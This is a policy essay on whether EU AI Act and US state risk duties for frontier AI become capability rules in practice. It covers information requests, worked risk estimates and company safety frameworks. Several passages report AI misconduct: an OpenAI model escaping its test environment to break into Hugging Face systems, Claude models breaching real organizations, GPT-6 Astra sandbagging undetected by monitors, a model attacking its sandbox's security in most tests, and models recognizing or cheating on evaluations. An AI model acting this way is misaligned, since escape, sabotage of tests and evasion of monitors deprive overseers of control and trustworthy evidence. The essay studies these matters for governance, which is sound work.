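Standard uplift figures would be better evidence of risk than a model's score on a biology exam, because they measure what people can do with the model's help. They would not measure how many people want to cause harm or whether those people can obtain the materials. If the AI Office treated a particular uplift figure as the limit of acceptable risk, it would still be applying a capability rule, though with a more realistic test.

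GovAI also wants companies to name a specific response to each capability threshold. Alder might specify that if Heron increased beginners' success by more than ten percentage points, it would give detailed laboratory help only to vetted users. The Code already requires a general description of the safeguards for each tier, but a company can describe them too loosely to commit itself to any particular action. A named response would be easier to enforce. It could also encourage officials to check only whether Heron had passed ten points, and to take no action on a model at nine.

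Several of GovAI's other priorities cover situations that a capability threshold leaves out. Companies have mostly evaluated the versions of models they release to the public. They have paid attention less consistently to "trusted access" programs, which may give selected users a version with fewer restrictions, and GovAI wants companies to assess those programs separately. It also recommends that they test how well safeguards resist misuse and set up procedures for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological risks after release. These steps could distinguish two companies whose models have identical biology scores.

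The recommendations are not binding, and some depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code. An earlier GovAI report, Sudarshan and Righetti's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, carries a notice that it gives its authors' views and that GovAI's technical reports are not formally peer reviewed. GovAI's place in the consortium may help its proposals reach officials, but does not make them AI Office policy.

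### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely because 29 August was a Saturday, though the AI Office may have sent the requests in batches.

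Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other was for summaries of training data and details of copyright compliance, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

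Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead reports that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security. Mondaq's account fits better with the Code's estimate that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under its safety chapter. Both accounts agree on the more important legal point, that a request is a preliminary step, and Arab48 notes that a request does not show that a company has broken the law.

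Companies would be unwise to ignore the document titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, providers of certain AI *systems* need not answer a simple request, but they risk a fine if they answer and mislead officials. For general-purpose *models*, Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission require documents and other information needed to show compliance. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. A company with poor records of how people use its model might therefore have the model technically examined.

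Companies can come to treat a regulator's question as a requirement before any official has ruled on the answer. Article 55 requires model evaluation but does not mention outside evaluators, whereas the Code normally requires signatories to use them. Suppose the AI Office asks a company that has not signed the Code which independent evaluators tested its model. If none did, the company could say so without admitting a breach, but its lawyers would probably want to explain why its internal tests were good enough. Next time, the company might find it easier to hire an evaluator than to write the explanation. Competitors' lawyers who hear about the question might advise their clients to hire one too.

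Similarly, some handlers of British injury claims treated a sample list of documents as definitive. The AI Office's questions may have more influence than that list, because the office will also judge the answers.

Commentary on the requests can strengthen the expectation. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have prepared their documentation and either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". But a company that has not signed has to comply with the Act, not with the Code's chapters. A client who took Mätzler's phrase literally would think that the chapters were mandatory and that not signing only changed how to comply with them.

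More guidance on testing is likely. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that the Commission draws on a scientific panel of 60 experts and will advise companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to test them, according to Arab48. The length matters because a two-day test may miss abilities that a two-month test would find. If the AI Office published a minimum period, officials could easily check whether companies had met it.

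### Incidents and complaints

Two developers disclosed serious incidents shortly before enforcement began. An OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for answers to its test. Three of Anthropic's Claude models breached real organizations during cybersecurity tests because a configuration error had left their test environments connected to the internet. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes both as the kind of incident the EU wants to prevent.

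A capability score would have shown that these models were good at hacking, but not that a test environment had an internet connection. Another company could have tested an equally capable model without harming anyone. The AI Office asked about security within weeks of the disclosures, although the timing may be a coincidence, since its power to enforce the duties began on 2 August.

In September, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) reported that OpenAI had notified the authorities of an incident that the AI Act may not have required it to report. Commitment 9 of the Code covers such reports. Reporting a doubtful case takes some staff time and draws unwelcome attention, but staying silent could look worse if officials learned of the incident later. If OpenAI's competitors reason the same way, companies may begin reporting incidents that fall outside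 the legal definition. The AI Office would then have more evidence of how models cause harm in practice, including during developers' own tests.

It has also opened channels for information that companies might not volunteer. People with inside knowledge of a model provider can report concerns anonymously through a whistleblower tool. A company that builds products on another company's model can complain if it suspects a breach of Articles 53 to 55. The general complaints tool does not cover those duties, so a member of the public cannot use it to report that Alder has underestimated a systemic risk.

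Early enforcement may increase demand for specific rules. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until it is shown to comply could do more damage than a fine. A company under such an order would want the AI Office to name the exact steps for resuming use, and other companies would have good reason to follow the same steps.

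### Tests and evidence from use

The AI Office's requests to companies point towards evidence from real use more clearly than its technical contracts do. Its July remarks, its August questions about monitoring and its planned workshop on embedded evaluators all concern what happens beyond a single test. The Capgemini and FAR.AI contracts are meant to give it evaluation methods, and the center planned for 2027 will let it run more tests. Shared forecasts and GovAI's named responses would also make capability thresholds more important.

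These efforts are compatible, because a good assessment needs both kinds of evidence, but the tests are likely to become specific sooner. A contractor can deliver a set of hacking tasks by an agreed date, and the AI Office can run it on every provider's model. Usage data is harder to standardize, since one company may count suspicious accounts while another counts blocked requests. A company that improves its monitoring may also appear to have more misuse. By late 2027, an official assessing Heron might have a hacking score that can be compared with other models' scores, but only Alder's own description of who uses Heron and how.

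The August requests are the strongest evidence that tests won't displace everything else. They are the only step in the table that exposes model providers to penalties, and they covered security and monitoring as well as evaluation. How much this matters depends on how the AI Office responds to a poor answer about monitoring. If it accepts the answer because the model scored well in tests, companies will learn to treat questions about monitoring as a formality.

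## Do risk duties for AI become capability rules in practice?

The AI Office has yet to show how it would treat a model that scores well in tests but comes with poor evidence about its users. There is a general argument that the scores will usually decide the matter:

1. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and outsiders can hardly check a developer's estimate.
2. Outsiders can repeat a capability test and see whether they get the same result.
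3. Firms and regulators settle on what they can check.
4. A duty about risk therefore becomes, in practice, a duty about capability.

The argument that risk duties become capability rules in practice is partly right. It fits models with low capability scores better than models with high scores, because developers of high-scoring models have so far also examined the models' safeguards.

### Two models with the same capability

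Suppose two developers have equally capable models. Each year, ten people try to use each model for a catastrophic attack, and anyone who gets past the safeguards has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. One developer hosts its model on its own servers, where attackers get past the safeguards 1% of the time. The other publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download them and remove the safeguards.

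The hosted model is expected to cause 0.0001 catastrophes a year (10 × 0.01 × 0.001), or one every 10,000 years. The open-weight model is expected to cause 0.01 a year (10 × 1 × 0.001), or one every 100 years. If the regulator's limit is 0.001 a year, the hosted model is at a tenth of the limit and the open-weight model is at ten times the limit. Both models are in the same capability tier, so a regulator that decides by tier has to allow both or forbid both.

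A tier that also requires safeguards may treat the hosted and open-weight models differently, depending on its wording. If developers must stop at least 90% of attempts, the hosted model passes and the open-weight model fails. If they only have to add a filter, the open-weight developer could comply by publishing its model with a filter that any user can delete.

Even the 90% requirement only works while the other figures stay the same:

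| Model | Attempts a year | Chance of passing the safeguards | Chance of success after that | Expected catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001 |
| Open weights | 10 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Hosted, with more attackers | 200 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.002 |
| Less capable, open weights | 10 | 100% | 0.02% | 0.002 |

The hosted model with 200 attempts a year still meets the 90% requirement, but its risk is twice the limit. The less capable open-weight model also poses twice the permitted risk, but it might score too low for anyone to ask about its safeguards.

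### How good does a risk estimate have to be?

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons why AI risk is hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, so analysts depend on models and expert judgment. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their AI models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about possible attackers.

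Waiting for more data would not help much. To be 95% confident that a model causes fewer than 0.001 catastrophes a year, a regulator would need about 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. Fifteen providers, each running one such model, would take 200 years to build up that record.

A rough estimate can still be useful. Suppose the 0.1% chance of success in the example could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The hosted model's risk would then be between 0.00001 and 0.001, which is still at or below the limit, and the open-weight model's would be between 0.001 and 0.1, which is still at or above it. The open-weight model would be 100 times as risky as the hosted one whatever the true figure was, because both calculations use it. But an estimate this rough would not settle whether the hosted model with 200 attempts a year is within the limit, because its risk could be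 anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.02.

Some of the other figures are easier to check. Testers can attack a model's safeguards a thousand times and count how many attacks succeed, and the developer of a hosted model can search its logs for suspicious accounts.

Incentives may be a bigger problem than uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could use the uncertainty to produce the low risk estimate they want. A regulator could make its own estimates, which takes expertise, or require companies to split the work among assessors so that none of them can easily steer the total. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps someone acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it.

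Two papers from December 2025 show how such an estimate might work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it in nine models of cyber risk. The researchers divide each attack into steps, using a public catalogue of hackers' methods called MITRE ATT&CK. They estimate the risk with little or no AI, then ask experts how an AI model with a given benchmark score would change each part of the estimate.

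As an invented example, suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success causes €1 million in damage. The expected damage is €10 million a year. If experts think a model would let each group attempt three attacks and succeed 8% of the time, the expected damage rises to €24 million, so the model adds €14 million. The experts give ranges instead of single numbers, so a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of possible totals.

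The researchers found that AI made attacks faster, more effective and able to reach more targets. They acknowledge "significant uncertainty" in their estimates, but argue that publishing the details lets experts see exactly where they disagree. With this method, an official could reject a company's figure for the number of attackers without rejecting the whole estimate.

These risk models still depend on capability tests, because they use benchmark scores to estimate how much AI helps attackers. If a company updated the score for each new AI model but never updated the number of attackers or the state of defenses, its risk estimate would change only when capability did. An official who relied on that estimate would in effect be applying a capability rule, even though the estimate was in euros.

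Cybercrime is also unusually well suited to risk estimation. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, point out that security experts have long measured cyber risk, that organizations already report many incidents, and that AI will probably cause minor harms before major ones. They consider the severity of a loss of control much harder to estimate, and think some harms to fundamental rights may not be quantifiable at all. The claim that nobody can estimate the risk is therefore much stronger for loss of control than for ransomware.

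### How easily can outsiders check a capability result?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good test of how far outsiders can check capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal.

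Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the test's answers during training, so it built an internal version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The internal version is probably better evidence of capability, but outsiders can't easily repeat it because OpenAI keeps it private.

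OpenAI also ran Astra with a level of access that most customers do not get. An outsider with an ordinary account would meet more safeguards and might conclude that the model was less capable. When experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it built working attacks on both. Somebody still had to decide whether these results met the definition, which refers to "many" critical systems but gives no number.

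A high result is strong evidence, because the maker of the software can run the attack and see whether it works. A low result is weaker evidence, since the testers may not have tried hard enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats one round of testing as showing the minimum a model can do. Models might also hide their abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in tests without the monitors detecting it, though OpenAI otherwise found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety restrictions. Capability results are least reliable when they are low, which is when a capability rule would require no further investigation.

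Anthropic has even preferred to assess risk because capability was too hard to judge. It committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. As Anthropic repeats in its report on Opus 4.6, it did this to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. The report concludes that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions is "very low but not negligible". Outsiders can examine the argument for that conclusion, though they can't verify it by rerunning a test.

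### Deriving capability thresholds from risk limits

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed a compromise between risk-based and capability-based rules. They suggested deriving capability thresholds from a risk limit and then relying mainly on those thresholds.

In the worked example, the limit is 0.001 catastrophes a year and each model faces ten attempts a year. If anyone can download the model, the limit allows each attempt at most a 0.01% chance of success (0.001 ÷ 10). If the developer hosts the model and its safeguards stop 99% of attempts, the limit allows those that get through up to a 1% chance (0.001 ÷ (10 × 0.01)). The same risk limit produces two capability thresholds 100 times apart, so a developer that copied a competitor's threshold without checking how the competitor released its models could be far too strict or far too lax.

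Koessler and colleagues wanted the risk limit to "inform" the capability thresholds, not determine them. They would let a company keep a threshold that seemed too high if the company had good reasons to distrust the risk estimate or if the capability brought large benefits. They also noticed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. This can make thresholds too strict, for instance when malicious users have no access to the model.

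Later work differs on how much tiers should depend on capability. Jonas Schuett, who helped write the 2024 proposal, also contributed to *Risk Tiers* (Caputo et al.), which draws on an expert meeting convened by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The paper recommends defining tiers by numerical risk where possible, by scenarios where it isn't, and by capabilities only where neither works. A month later, the final Code made capability a compulsory part of the tiers for its four named risks.

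The December 2025 cyber models are the kind of tool that the 2024 proposal needed, because they connect benchmark scores to expected harm. A company could use them to work out the score at which an AI system would exceed the company's risk limit. OpenAI's published tiers don't include such a calculation.

### What companies put in their frameworks

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the requirements of both the Code and California's SB 53. The company says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But it makes these estimates "where appropriate and practicable" with tiers that describe what a model could do or help someone do. The highest cyber tier is almost identical to the Critical capability threshold. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes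 the risk of a model contributing to an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but no tier includes a probability of such an incident.

This supports the argument that firms settle on what they can check. A company can satisfy a requirement to estimate risk by assigning a model to a capability tier. However, OpenAI also assesses "residual risk", the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and says it considers the scale and probability of harm in that assessment.

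OpenAI has set no tiers for harmful manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing before it. A company that finds a capability hard to measure may therefore turn to evidence from real use. The AI Office might object, since the Code requires measurable tiers for manipulation.

The November 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the Code, ties risk tiers more closely to capabilities. It adds a note to companies that "Risk tiers should be defined in terms of capabilities". In the sample text, a model reaches the first cyber tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking tasks that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A second cyber tier, also new in November, starts at 40 hours.

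METR's sample tier for biological and chemical weapons shows how a precaution can become a threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each treated one of their models as possibly dangerous because they could not be sure it was safe. Under the template, any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks is presumed to belong in the tier unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise. A company that adopted this text would be classifying its own models by comparing them with three models its competitors were unsure about.

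In the August version, METR warned that benchmark scores do not map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm. It also cited an example of a numerical risk limit, which was a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model would enable someone to damage critical infrastructure. A company could include a limit like this when it judges overall risk, but the Code does not require one.

### Anthropic's risk reports

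Anthropic has changed its voluntary policy in the opposite direction. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, introduced regular Risk Reports covering all its models. In version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), these reports and their external review take up a main section, while notes on the company's older safety levels are in an appendix. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the change as less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall risk. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model.)

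One reason for the change may be that the tests had become too easy. According to the same summary, Mythos Preview reached the top of many of them, so Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low depended on judgment. A test that every new model passes is easy to repeat, but a regulator can learn little from it about how the models differ.

An overall judgment is harder to enforce than a threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. External review could partly make up for this difficulty, because reviewers can question assumptions even if they can't reproduce the numbers. Anthropic says the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request external reviews of Risk Reports since April.

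Capability still influences which models get a full assessment. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model did not advance "the capability frontier" beyond Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risks remained low given its safeguards. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic did not write a new Risk Report because of the finding about capability, so Opus 4.8 inherited Mythos Preview's risk profile.

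This shortcut is reasonable if the new model has equally good safeguards and similar users. It can fail, as in the worked example, where the less capable open-weight model was 20 times as risky as the more capable hosted one.

Anthropic does look at more than capability when it compares models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, and that Anthropic found no new concerning alignment properties (alignment is how far a model behaves as its developer intends). Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the frontier either, but its *System Card* (2026) rates its alignment risk as very low "though higher than for previous Sonnet models", a finding that would be irrelevant under a pure capability rule.

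### What the "Critical" label decided

OpenAI's label for Astra did not settle whether the company could release it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before release, and a model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. Reaching a threshold requires OpenAI to assess how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place.

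In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It confirmed the designation on September 1 and released Astra two days later, after concluding that the safeguards were sufficient. At first, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

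OpenAI therefore gave different users different access to the same model, as it would under a risk duty. But it was applying its own policy, and no regulator has yet made a similar decision and published its reasons.

OpenAI cited evidence about safeguards and propensities as well as capability. In a test of safeguards against cyber "jailbreaks" (prompts that try to trick a model into helping with something it should refuse), Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. To test propensity, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

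But OpenAI did not say how low the risk had to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, said it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". An official reviewing the release could confirm that Astra had crossed the threshold, that OpenAI had added safeguards and that the test results had improved, but not that the remaining risk was below a limit, because OpenAI published no limit. For high-scoring models, current practice therefore looks like a capability threshold combined with required safeguards.

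News reports can make a capability threshold sound like a finding about risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) says OpenAI determined that Astra represents a "critical" cybersecurity risk, but the company's designation was about capability. OpenAI has contributed to the confusion by calling its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", as Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024.

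### Can safeguard tests supply a probability?

The test prompts behind Astra's refusal rate in the worked example are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI has other protections that may catch a request the model fails to refuse, so the rate does not mean that attackers get past the safeguards 8.5% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that earlier models' scores on the company's jailbreak tests do not represent their performance in ordinary use, because the prompts were designed to defeat those models. Part of Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore come from the choice of prompts.

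Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). OpenAI runs a more relevant test, in which automated attackers adjust their approach after each answer and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Results for different numbers of attempts are more useful for estimating risk than one average refusal rate.

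If a model never attacks the surrounding systems in 100 tests, its true attack rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The rate could be higher outside testing if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to emphasize that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

These tests are still useful to a regulator because they measure something that varies between equally capable models. Outsiders with suitable access can repeat many of them, so the argument that outsiders can check only capability is wrong. The hardest figure to obtain is the chance that someone the model has helped will then complete an attack.

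### What state laws require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets numerical thresholds for computing power and severity of harm but not for capability. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk, so the term could mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

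California's act lets developers decide where to set capability thresholds. According to the clause reproduced in METR's template, they must describe how they define and assess thresholds for whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". They must also describe how they use safeguards to reduce the risks they find.

New York's legislature first passed a much more direct risk duty. Its June 2025 version of the RAISE Act prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that followed California's approach. The amendments replaced the prohibition with duties to publish and follow a safety framework. The open-ended duty was therefore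 replaced by legislators themselves, not turned into a specific rule through guidance or practice. Neither New York nor California put a capability level in its statute.

In California, a developer's own framework defines much of what its safety duties require, and the attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer does not follow its framework. OpenAI uses one framework for California and the EU, so California could also hold it to the capability tiers it wrote to satisfy the Code.

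This can make legal compliance a poor guide to risk. If the developer of the hosted model in the worked example promised not to release any model above a certain hacking score and then released one, it would break the law even though the model's risk was only a tenth of the example's limit. The open-weight developer could release a model with ten times the risk limit and still comply, provided its framework allowed the release.

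SB 53 does give officials one way to raise the question of risk directly, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the open-weight developer publicly described its risk as very low, the attorney general could challenge that statement even if the developer had followed every threshold. The developer would have a defense if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so the dispute might depend on how the developer had estimated the probability.

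## Do hardened duties still reduce risk, and can hardening be steered?

The open-weight developer in the worked example could keep every promise in its framework while its model posed ten times the permitted risk. Hardening can still be worthwhile, because an open duty does little good if careless companies ignore it and officials cannot prove a breach. Hardening should be judged by comparing the risk that remains with the checklist to the risk that would remain without it.

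### A floor or a ceiling

Suppose four developers each have a model that would cause €100 million of expected harm a year without safeguards. Under an open duty, the two careful developers each prevent 90% of their model's expected harm, and the two careless ones each prevent 20%. The regulator then publishes a checklist.

| Situation | Harm remaining from each developer (€ million) | Total |
|---|---|---|
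| Open duty only | 10, 10, 80, 80 | 180 |
| List prevents 60%, and everyone does exactly that | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 160 |
| List prevents 60%, and the careful developers still prevent 90% | 10, 10, 40, 40 | 100 |
| List prevents 40%, and everyone does exactly that | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 240 |

A checklist does the most good when it forces weak firms to improve and strong firms keep doing more than it requires. It can increase total harm if strong firms cut back to the minimum. A generous safe harbor makes that more likely, because extra precautions then cost money without adding legal protection.

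Specific steps also help regulators. If every developer runs the same hacking test under the same conditions, officials can compare the results and explain why they treated two companies differently. Schuett and colleagues add that officials can usually check compliance more easily and cheaply with a rule than with a principle. The history of toxic air pollution also supports using specific steps, since the EPA moved much faster once Congress let it base its standards on the best performers' technology.

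### Gaps, old tests and gaming

Any list leaves something out, and a list of tests for AI models may also become outdated quickly. Schuett and colleagues emphasize elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capabilities by giving it tools, better instructions or extra training. The best technique can differ between models, so a rule that prescribed this year's technique could make next year's model look less capable than it is, even if testers followed the rule exactly.

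Firms may also put their effort into passing the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Schuett and colleagues cite the scandal as an example of firms gaming rules.

An AI developer could do something similar without writing any special software. Alder, the invented company, might train its model Heron to refuse tasks that resemble the simulated company network in its hacking test. Heron's success rate on the test could fall from 43% to 30%, well within tier 1, while it remained just as good at attacking real networks. Alder's engineers might even believe they had made the model safer.

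Whoever writes the list can also shape it in their own favor. A developer that runs its models on its own servers benefits from a list that requires many server-side filters, which it already uses and an open-weight competitor cannot match. The filters may be good protection, but the competitor will reasonably suspect the developer's motive. Schuett and colleagues recommend leaving less detail to standards bodies if industry dominates them. They also suggest that regulators keep the power to decide whether following a technical standard earns a presumption of conformity.

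### When a company policy becomes proof

American employment law offers evidence that a legal duty can turn into a check for paperwork. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but left much of what that meant in practice to be settled later. Employers responded with grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies, some of which worked well while others did little in practice.

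Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule* (2011), studied how judges treated these arrangements. They drew a random sample of 1,024 federal employment-discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and coded each one for three levels of influence:

- Reference: the judge mentions a company structure, such as a grievance procedure.
- Relevance: the judge treats the structure as bearing on whether the employer discriminated.
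- Deference: the judge infers from the structure's existence that the employer did not discriminate, without examining whether it works.

Suppose an employee complains that her manager passed her over because of her sex. The judge refers to the company's complaints office if he merely notes that it exists, and treats it as relevant if he asks whether she used it. He defers to it if he concludes from the office's existence that the company treats women fairly, without asking whether the office has ever upheld a complaint.

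Judges deferred more often over the period. According to Edelman and colleagues, companies came to see these structures as signs of compliance, and the courts later adopted that view. Judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little power and when the legal theory required them to rule on something about the organization that nobody could observe directly.

The Supreme Court made part of this practice official in two harassment cases in 1998. It gave employers a defense if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. The defense does not apply if the harassment led to a firing, demotion or similar action. A written policy is not enough to satisfy this test, but it is the obvious first piece of evidence for an employer's lawyer to present.

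Using the same data, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers did much better in court when judges relied uncritically on the presence of company structures. This correlation in court opinions does not prove that deference changed the outcomes. Employers with good procedures may have discriminated less, and a judge who had already decided for the employer may have cited its policies as a convenient reason.

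The sample is also limited because most disputes never reach a written opinion, and cases that settle may differ from those that do not. Nor can the opinions show how much discrimination took place. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a response to Edelman's later book on the same theory, raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. A complaints office set up to impress judges could still help employees if they began to use it.

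The closest AI parallel to the study is a company's Safety and Security Framework, rather than a model's test score. Like an anti-harassment policy, a framework describes committees, procedures and responsibilities, and the probability of a catastrophe is at least as hard to observe as an employer's motives. The AI Office could therefore come to treat the existence of a detailed framework as evidence that the risk is acceptable. The duty would then harden into a rule about how the company is organized, and the model's capabilities might matter very little.

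But the AI Office has advantages that the judges lacked. It can request information without waiting for an injured person to sue, and it can evaluate a model itself. It also deals with the same few companies repeatedly, so it can find out whether last year's procedures worked. That familiarity might also make its officials more trusting, and a study of judges can't show which effect will be stronger.

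### When the test itself misleads

Unlike a framework document, a capability test examines the model itself, but the model may be able to tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that, given one random example of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92.

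A model that can recognize a test may not behave differently in one. The researchers asked the models directly whether they were being tested, and a model might never consider that question during an ordinary evaluation. But the concern is more serious because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly without its monitors noticing. A model that could both recognize a test and hide its ability would resemble Volkswagen's cars, though nobody would have had to program it to deceive.

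Cheating creates a different problem. In June 2026, METR reported three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

An invented example shows why scoring matters. Suppose a model attempts 100 hacking tasks that would each take an expert eight hours. It solves 45 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 35.

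| How the tester scores cheating | Success rate | Does the model succeed at least half the time? |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 45 of 100 (45%) | No |
| By leaving those attempts out | 45 of 80 (56%) | Yes |
| As success | 65 of 100 (65%) | Yes |

METR's template for a safety framework starts its first cyber tier at a 50% success rate on tasks of this length, so the scoring method would determine whether the model needed that tier's safeguards. Either method can reasonably be defended, since a model that finds the answer key has not shown that it can do the task, but one that breaks into the scoring system has shown some hacking skill. A rule that specifies only "at least 50%" leaves this choice to the tester, so a duty that looks fixed may still depend on an important judgment.

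### Would a risk estimate do better?

Defenders of capability rules can reply that risk estimates rely on the same tests. The December 2025 cyber models, for example, start from benchmark scores. If a model hides its hacking ability on those tests, the results will mislead regulators who use risk estimates as well as those who use capability thresholds. The estimate may even be harder to correct, because the error is harder to find among its many other assumptions.

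This reply is right about the shared input, but a risk estimate can include doubt about the test. Suppose Heron scores below a threshold, and experts think there is a 20% chance that it is hiding its ability. If the expected harm is €1 million a year when the score is accurate and €50 million when it is not, the combined expected harm is €10.8 million (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50). A simple threshold would treat Heron as if the €1 million figure were certain. However, the 20% is a judgment, and Alder would have an incentive to argue for 2%, which would reduce the total to about €2 million.

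A risk estimate also uses evidence from outside the test, such as Alder's logs of suspicious accounts, which a pure capability rule would exclude. Unreliable tests are therefore a reason to combine kinds of evidence, but they do not make the other evidence more accurate.

### From principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues offer a method for deciding how far a duty should harden and who should harden it. They apply it to each requirement separately, because a law can sensibly fix reporting deadlines while leaving the choice of safeguards open. They also distinguish between legislation, regulations and voluntary technical standards, each normally more specific than the last.

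Four questions set the maximum level of detail:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear which behavior would reduce it?
- How important is legal certainty?
- Do companies' incentives match the purpose of the requirement?

Another four help decide who should supply the detail:

- Who has the expertise and information?
- How often will the requirement need updating, and how hard is that?
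- Whose incentives match its purpose?
- Can higher-level bodies supervise those to whom they delegate?

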